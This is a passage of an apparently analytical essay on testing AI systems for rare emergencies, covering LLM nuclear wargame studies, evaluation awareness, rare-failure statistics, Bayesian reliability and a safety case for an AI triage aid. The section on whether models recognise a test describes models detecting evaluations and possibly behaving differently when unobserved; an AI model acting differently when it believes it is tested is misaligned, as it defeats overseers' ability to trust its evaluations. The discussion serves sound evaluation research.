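Part of the difference arises because one study counted games and the other counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in 28% of games that long (1 − 0.98¹⁶). That is still far below 100%, so the scenarios, opponents and instructions must account for the rest of the difference. Depending on the test chosen, one could get almost any estimate of how likely GPT-5.2 is to recommend a nuclear strike.

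### What human players can validate

Researchers can at least compare the AI's choices with those of human experts playing the same game. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, respond to a fictional clash between American and Chinese ships near Taiwan. They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate such teams, and ran 80 games for each set-up.

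GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the humans in how often it chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of GPT-4 for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9, though some real differences may have gone undetected. All three models are now far out of date, and the more lasting finding is probably how they failed to imitate people. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the simulated decisions, and the simulated team members hardly ever disagreed.

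A close match would have shown that a model could stand in for experts in this game, which would help a designer who can't afford another 48 teams. It wouldn't have shown that the model gives good advice, because the designers built the game to have no best action and the experts have never managed a war between nuclear powers. The experts' choices may not predict what they would do in a real crisis. League and Dawson point out that games push players towards action in a way that reality doesn't.

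Some comparisons with humans are still informative. If nearly all the expert teams hold fire and a model shoots, researchers should find out why before the model is used to give advice. They can also check whether people and models react to the same changes in a scenario. In the Taiwan game, the experts and all three models responded to whether China was trying to escalate, but only GPT-3.5 responded to how well the crew had trained.

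Real crises provide another point of comparison. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, compares its models' actions with those of governments in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. That record can show whether a model is unusually aggressive early in a dispute, but not what happens after two nuclear powers start firing nuclear weapons at each other. The governments also didn't always act wisely.

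### Whether models recognise a test

All these results apply to a real crisis only if a model would behave the same way there as in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, then asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a real need.

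The AUCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, where guessing would score 0.5. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model tested did best, and newer models have since been released. The scores measure how well a model makes this judgment when asked, but not how often it does so unprompted or whether it acts on the answer.

Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' statements that they are in a test have little effect on what they do. The same paper cites Nayan and colleagues' finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering a model's internal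 signals for "this is a test" changed its safety-related behaviour. Both results could be right, since a model can register a test internally without mentioning it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model frequently said it was being tested and the organisation therefore considered its results unreliable.

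Testers have some protection if a model can't always tell a test from a real situation. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it believes a situation is real, and it mistakes 15% of tests for real situations. It would misbehave in about 15 of every hundred tests. A more cautious model, which misbehaved only when it was nearly certain the situation was real, might pass all hundred.

A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is, since it might do something violent because it can tell that nobody will get hurt. Touchent described the exercise as an academic game in his prompt because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. With the game framing, Sonnet 4.6 launched in up to 97% of runs in English. Its refusals might better predict what it would do for a real government, although a real government might also describe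 its question as a game.

Responders know when they are in a drill, and this can greatly affect their behaviour. The staff at Heidelberg knew the date of theirs and knew that the casualties were actors. The ambulance clinicians in Ryan and colleagues' survey reported using formal triage far more often in training than in real incidents. Much of that gap probably comes from danger and confusion at real scenes rather than from people performing for an examiner, but either way, anyone judging by training alone would have overestimated how often they would use the scheme.

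Researchers have more ways to study whether an AI behaves differently when it is tested. They can give a model the same case with and without the signs of a test, or alter its internal signals, neither of which is possible with a paramedic. They can also check its behaviour in ordinary use, but they lack that check for rare disasters.

### Ten thousand runs of one scenario

A human team can play a scenario only once without knowing what comes next, which was a problem in the Ten Second Triage field test. A language model can start each run with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can repeat one scenario thousands of times, or change a single sentence and run it again.

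Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a very good way to measure its consistency. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in a random order. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of these questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that asked each question only once would miss this variation. Consistency doesn't guarantee safety, though, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

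More runs can't correct a badly chosen scenario. In Touchent's version where the model's side is already winning, Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 English runs. With so few runs, the true rate for that prompt could be anywhere from about 23% to 59%, and 10,000 runs would narrow this to about one percentage point either way. But when Touchent added an instruction to do all the analysis in English, which was already the language of the prompt, the rate rose to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37%. A more precise figure for the first prompt would not have predicted the rise to 93%, and nobody knows which wording a real adviser would use.

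A small calculation shows how to spend a fixed number of runs. If researchers test *k* versions of a scenario *n* times each, the standard error of the average launch rate is

√(B/k + W/(kn)),

where B is the variance between versions and W is the average variance between runs of the same version. Suppose launch rates average 50% and have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between versions, so that B is 0.09 and W is 0.16. Running one version 10,000 times gives a standard error of 30 points. Running 100 versions once each gives 5 points, with a hundredth of the computing. The storm experiment had the same limit, since its 5,100 forecasts from each training set still covered only 20 storms.

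Even 100 versions can share a mistake if the same people wrote them all. Two experts wrote the 151 scenarios for Jensen and colleagues. Other specialists reviewed them, and military officers checked a subset and judged every scenario in it valid. That is reasonable evidence that the scenarios are plausible, but it is expert opinion, like the survival estimates behind the Sacco method, about events that nobody has experienced. A weather model's developers, by contrast, can check their assumptions against next year's hurricanes.

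Repeating a wargame is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that open-ended wargames should serve for now as stress tests of AI advisers, and that doing well in one isn't a safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use). If a model recommends a first strike in 3 of 10,000 runs, its developers can read those three transcripts and look for the cause. Ten runs would have had about a 0.3% chance of producing even one such recommendation.

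## How many events are enough, and how partial evidence can be combined

Researchers can rerun a wargame 10,000 times, but they have to wait for each real disaster. If a triage tool has gone through several disasters without a serious failure, a short calculation can show how reassuring that record should be.

Let *p* be the chance that the tool fails seriously in any one disaster. If the disasters are independent, the chance of *n* in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

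(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this formula for small trials of new treatments. Taking logarithms gives a simpler version. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who report a series of operations with no deaths or complications.

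If a tool gets through 29 disasters without a failure, as many as the survey of military medics covered, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 10%, so it could still fail in one disaster out of ten. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 disasters without a failure. The medics' 29 events were spread over 26 years, and at that rate 299 would take nearly 270 years. A single failure along the way would raise the number needed to 473.

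The rule also works only if someone can tell whether the tool failed. After the Amsterdam air crash, there were too few triage records to judge that.

### Why 148 patients can count as nine

Counting patients instead of disasters can overstate the evidence, because patients in one disaster share the same crews, weather and hospitals. The California train crash alone supplied 148 patients. Of those who got tags that were too urgent, 22 had been on backboards. If one habit of the crews caused all 22 errors, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 22.

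The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike patients from the same event are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than patients from different events, and 1 if they are identical. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. It also gives the formula for the design effect, which is how many times more patients a study needs because of the clustering:

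design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1), where m is the number of patients per event.

With 148 patients and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 147 = 15.7. Dividing 148 by 15.7 gives an effective sample of about nine patients. The same number of patients would give a much larger effective sample if they came from several events.

| 148 patients from | Effective sample, ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
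|---|---|---|---|
| 1 event | 38 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 events of 37 | 86 | 32 | 18 |
| 37 events of 4 | 140 | 114 | 93 |

A bigger crash would add little information, because with a ρ of 0.1 the effective sample from one event can never exceed ten, however many people are hurt.

In the California crash, 44.6% of the tags were correct. If the patients were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 37% to 53%. With an effective sample of nine, it runs from roughly 13% to 76%, so the result gives little information about how accurate START would be in the next crash.

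The 0.1 is an assumption, because a single event provides no information about how much events differ. *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design* (Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues, 2023) criticises a trial in Thailand that gave a treatment for depression to one group of older people and compared them with one other group. No analysis could separate the effect of the treatment from differences between the groups. The comparison of triage methods after the El Paso shooting has the same flaw. Only one hospital used each method, so even a thousand patients at each would not have shown whether the method or the hospital caused a difference in results.

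AI could make clustering worse because copies of the same software share every flaw, even in disasters years apart, whereas two ambulance crews may misremember START in different ways.

Clustered failures can also make a clean record misleading. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that in some situations a run without failures should give less confidence than a run with a few. A long clean run may come from a reliable system, or from an unreliable one whose failures come in bursts and that hasn't yet had its first burst. A few isolated failures are evidence against the second explanation.

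### The argument that testing can't show very high reliability

Engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem when they gave computers control of aircraft. The classic argument that testing can't establish the reliability such systems need comes from two 1993 papers, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Together, the papers use five premises.

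1. Some software has to be extraordinarily reliable. The usual requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.
2. A clean test supports a claim only about as long as the test itself. Someone with no other knowledge, who has watched software run for *t* hours without failing, should give even odds that it will fail within the next *t* hours. Even odds of lasting a billion hours therefore take a billion hours of testing. Running 10,000 copies at once doesn't rescue the test. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the first failure among all those copies would take 114 years on average.
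3. Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten the test enough. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each repair tends to remove a rarer fault than the last. In one military command system, the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault.
4. Backup programs don't avoid the problem. If three teams each write a program and the system follows the majority, it will be far more reliable than any one of them, provided that they fail independently. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 programs and a million inputs, the programs failed together much more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as before.
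5. The developers' past successes don't add much either. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will do so again is 11/12, or 92%.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that even if engineers built a system this reliable, nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time.

The first premise isn't true of triage. Nobody needs a triage tool that fails only once in a billion uses, and a failure rate of 1% per disaster might be a big improvement. The second premise is the problem, because there are so few disasters in which to test a tool.

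Butler and Finelli describe an exception that seems to fit triage well. If a system rarely receives input but processes it quickly, a short test can cover centuries of operation. For a system that gets one input a month and takes a tenth of a second per test, testing to the billion-to-one standard would take about 16 days. An AI triage tool might see one disaster a year, and its developers could simulate thousands in an afternoon.

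In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier argument and accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but say the remaining doubts are more about whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. In triage, these correspond to the simulated casualties and the reference standard. If there is a 10% chance that the simulator leaves out something that would make the tool fail, a million runs without a failure on that simulator would not reduce that chance.

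They also reject the common reading of their paper that no software can be shown to fail less often than once in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

### Adding what people already believe

Before a test begins, testers have already read the code, tried the tool on registry patients and watched crews use it in exercises. With Bayesian statistics, they can use this evidence to set a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and then update it with the test results.

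The trouble is that with very few failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and few people can defend a complete one. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, an assessor only has to state a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. After *n* tests without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is below a required limit *p* is at least

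θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In this worst case, a good system only just meets the goal and a bad one only just misses the limit, so the two are hardest to tell apart.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars, asking how many miles without a death would give 95% confidence that a car is as safe as a human driver. Their goal was a car 100 times safer than a human driver. The last column of the table applies the same formula to a hypothetical triage tool, with a goal of 0.1% and a limit of 1% for the share of disasters in which it fails.

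| Starting belief | Miles without a death | Disasters without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None (the classical 95% bound) | 275 million | 299 |
| 90% confident that the goal is met | 69 million | 83 |
| 10% confident that the goal is met | 476 million | 569 |

A strong starting belief cuts the number of disasters needed by almost three-quarters, to 83, but that is still more than most countries could wait for. Most of the final confidence also comes from the starting belief. The assessor who began 90% confident would be 92% confident after 29 clean disasters, so anyone disputing the result should examine the basis for the 90%.

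Failures can undo this advantage completely. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, a 2025 paper on these methods, finds cases in which no run of successes after a single failure is enough. This can happen when the assessor's belief allows that the software might be perfect. In the worst case, the whole 90% is then belief that the software is perfect, which one failure disproves.

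Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue against this much caution in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. They say it is "better to be candid than conservative", because cautious figures can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an old tool has failed in 5 of 50 disasters and a new one in none of 10. The upper bounds on their failure rates are about 20% and 26%, so a service that compared these bounds would keep the old tool. But if the service assumed before seeing the data that every failure rate was equally likely, the expected rates would be 12% for the old tool and 8% for the new one, which favours the new one.

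Each side seems right about a different kind of decision. A service that must choose between two tools should use its best estimate of each. A regulator judging a developer's claim has reason to be conservative, since the developer benefits from a favourable prior.

### When the AI changes between disasters

All these calculations assume that the same tool is used in every disaster. Developers may update an AI system several times a year, so the version that did well in one disaster may have been replaced before the next.

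Zhao and colleagues extended their method to updates, where the amount of further testing depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old car has just completed its 69 million miles and the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% another 170 million. For the invented triage tool after its 83 clean disasters, the same formula gives 24 more disasters at 99% confidence and 218 at 80%.

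The last figure, 218, is more than the old version needed in the first place because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met the goal. The assessor has no such starting confidence in the new version, only an 80% chance that it is no worse than the old one. An assessor with separate evidence about the new version should use that too.

Developers can raise their confidence in an update by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases and studying every difference. They can also freeze the version that responders use in disasters, but this leaves known faults in place.

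Changes of setting cause a similar problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses the example of an unchanged car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer in the same city. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 safely completed winter scenarios count as only about 120 summer ones, even though the move is to easier conditions. Triage tools usually have to go the other way, from ordinary ambulance calls to disasters, where an assessor could hardly be confident that conditions are no worse.

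### Getting more evidence from each event

Services can't order more disasters, but they can learn more from everyday work and from the disasters that happen.

One way to gather more evidence is to use the same tool every day. ASPR TRACIE's *On-Scene Mass Casualty Triage and Trauma Care* (2017), a collection of American government guidance, recommends applying everyday trauma criteria in mass-casualty incidents whenever they are relevant, because this gives crews practice. San Luis Obispo County in California does part of this. Its crews sort casualties with START first, then again at the scene with more detailed trauma criteria. Daily use provides data on thousands of patients over hundreds of days, so clustering matters much less. It can show whether crews remember the tool and whether its categories fit ordinary patients.

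Everyday calls with one patient don't test how a triage method works when crews must choose whom to leave behind. Okaloosa County practiced the Sacco method daily for two years, but had no mass-casualty incident in that time to test it on. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* and routine triage examines a tool meant for both everyday and mass-casualty use. Even perfect agreement between the tool and routine triage would only show that the tool reproduces everyday decisions.

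An AI can also run silently, receiving live information and recording its advice without showing it to anyone treating the patients. Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto used this method to test a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than guessing, partly because the format of the scans had changed. The team found the problem before it could harm a child, and after they corrected for such changes, the model did about as well as it had originally.

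Silent running also suits triage AI because the inputs are real, so a model has less chance of recognising a test and behaving differently. But nobody follows the AI's advice, so silent running can't show whether it would save lives or whether medics would trust it too much. If the AI assigns red and the medic assigns yellow, the patient's outcome follows from the medic's choice. Evidence from the Boston hospitals that scored patients in case ventilators ran out has the same limitation, because the hospitals never acted on the scores.

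Researchers can prepare a trial before an emergency. REMAP-CAP, an international trial of treatments for severe pneumonia, included plans for a pandemic before COVID-19 appeared. It was enrolling COVID-19 patients by March 2020, and within a year it had produced evidence that the arthritis drug tocilizumab improved survival in intensive care. British researchers similarly designed a triage study of emergency department patients after the 2009 influenza pandemic and left it dormant. They revived it in 2020 and collected data on more than 20,000 adults during the first wave. That study compared triage scores with patients' outcomes and didn't randomise anyone. New York could have prepared its ventilator lottery as a trial in the same way.

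Unlike a pandemic, which brings thousands of patients over months, a train crash is over in hours, so a trial that assigned triage schemes to whole ambulance services would need many incidents. Suppose a better scheme cuts deaths among critical patients from 20% to 15%, and each incident has 20 critical patients. Without clustering, a trial would need about 900 critical patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting this difference. With a ρ of 0.1, it would need about 2,600 in each group, or roughly 260 incidents altogether. Many incidents would have far fewer than 20 critical patients (the California crash had two), so several countries would have to take part for decades.

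Pooling incidents requires comparable records. In 2014 an international group of experts published a template for reporting the medical response to major incidents, so that reports from different countries would cover the same things. A shared definition of "critically injured" would have made Frykberg's comparison of bombings much easier to interpret. But a template can't recover what nobody wrote down at the scene, and services may be slower to report a bad response than a good one. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found a similar gap in software. They called the failure to document two decades of experience with critical systems a missed opportunity, and blamed some of the secrecy on commercial incentives. AI tools could at least record their inputs, advice and version number automatically.

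Finally, researchers can decide in advance what would count as failure. Kahn and colleagues did this for the California crash, so nobody could change the standard after START fell short of it. A service could commit itself to withdrawing an AI tool after one serious failure in its first ten disasters. This rule would catch a tool that fails in 20% of disasters about 89% of the time, and would wrongly reject one that fails in 1% of them about 10% of the time. Ten disasters are therefore enough to expose most very bad tools, though far too few to prove that a tool is good. The rule works only if the service defines a serious failure precisely enough for an outsider to recognise one.

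### A safety case for an AI triage aid

People can easily gather many kinds of partial evidence and declare the total sufficient. A safety case is meant to prevent this. It starts with the claim that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptable, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. Reviewers can then challenge the argument one step at a time.

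Many safety standards list good practices for developers to follow. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that engineers still hadn't agreed what following IEC 61508, a widely used standard, shows about a system's reliability. In a safety case, the developer has to make that connection explicitly, and statistical results can support individual steps of the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), for example, describes using conservative Bayesian methods to calculate how much confidence a self-driving car's road tests provide.

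Suppose a county wants to give its ambulance crews an AI triage aid. A responder describes each casualty aloud, the aid suggests a colour, and the responder decides. The county claims that using the aid in a mass-casualty incident will cause no more avoidable deaths than sorting without it.

| Step in the argument | Best evidence available | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The software applies its triage rule correctly | Automated tests on thousands of written cases | Yes |
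| 2. It gets accurate information at the scene | Exercises, where organisers often supply the vital signs | Partly |
| 3. Its categories fit everyday trauma patients | Registries, daily use and silent running | Partly, since reference standards disagree |
| 4. Its categories fit disaster casualties | A few disasters with very few critical patients | No |
| 5. Crews use it in a real disaster | Surveys, which suggest that crews often abandon formal triage | No |
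| 6. Responders notice its dangerous mistakes | None from disasters, though exercises could test this | No |
| 7. Following its advice costs no extra lives | Models that rely on experts' estimates of decline | No |
| 8. Each new version is at least as good | Comparisons on stored cases | Partly |

The aid could be tested on blast injuries withheld from its training, as in the hurricane tests. Failure could weaken the case at step 4, but a pass would strengthen it only a little, because the blast patients in a registry weren't competing with many other casualties for hospital care.

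Strong evidence for one step can't make up for a lack of evidence for another. If the county were 90% confident in each of the eight steps, and the doubts were independent, it could be only 43% confident that all eight hold. If the doubts never overlapped, it could be only 20% confident. The claim might still be true if a step fails, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that assuming it is false gives a safe estimate. The county also has no good reason to be 90% confident in the four unsupported steps.

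The county could fairly object that its present scheme, START, would do no better, since it would also lack support at steps 4, 5 and 7. Suda and colleagues found no triage algorithm shown to be superior in all respects, and their guideline could recommend only training and regular exercises. The objection is a good reply to anyone who demands proof only for the AI aid, but it doesn't establish the county's claim, because the aid could fail in new ways, such as giving every crew the same wrong advice at once.

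A more promising response is to rely less on the aid. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, for instance, engineers could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which encouraged them to add separate protection. The county could allow the aid to raise the priority a responder gives a patient but never to lower it. The aid could then alert a crew to someone like the bus driver with the hidden bleed, and its mistakes could not move a casualty from red to yellow. It could still add unnecessary red tags, which would do the most harm when ambulances are scarce.
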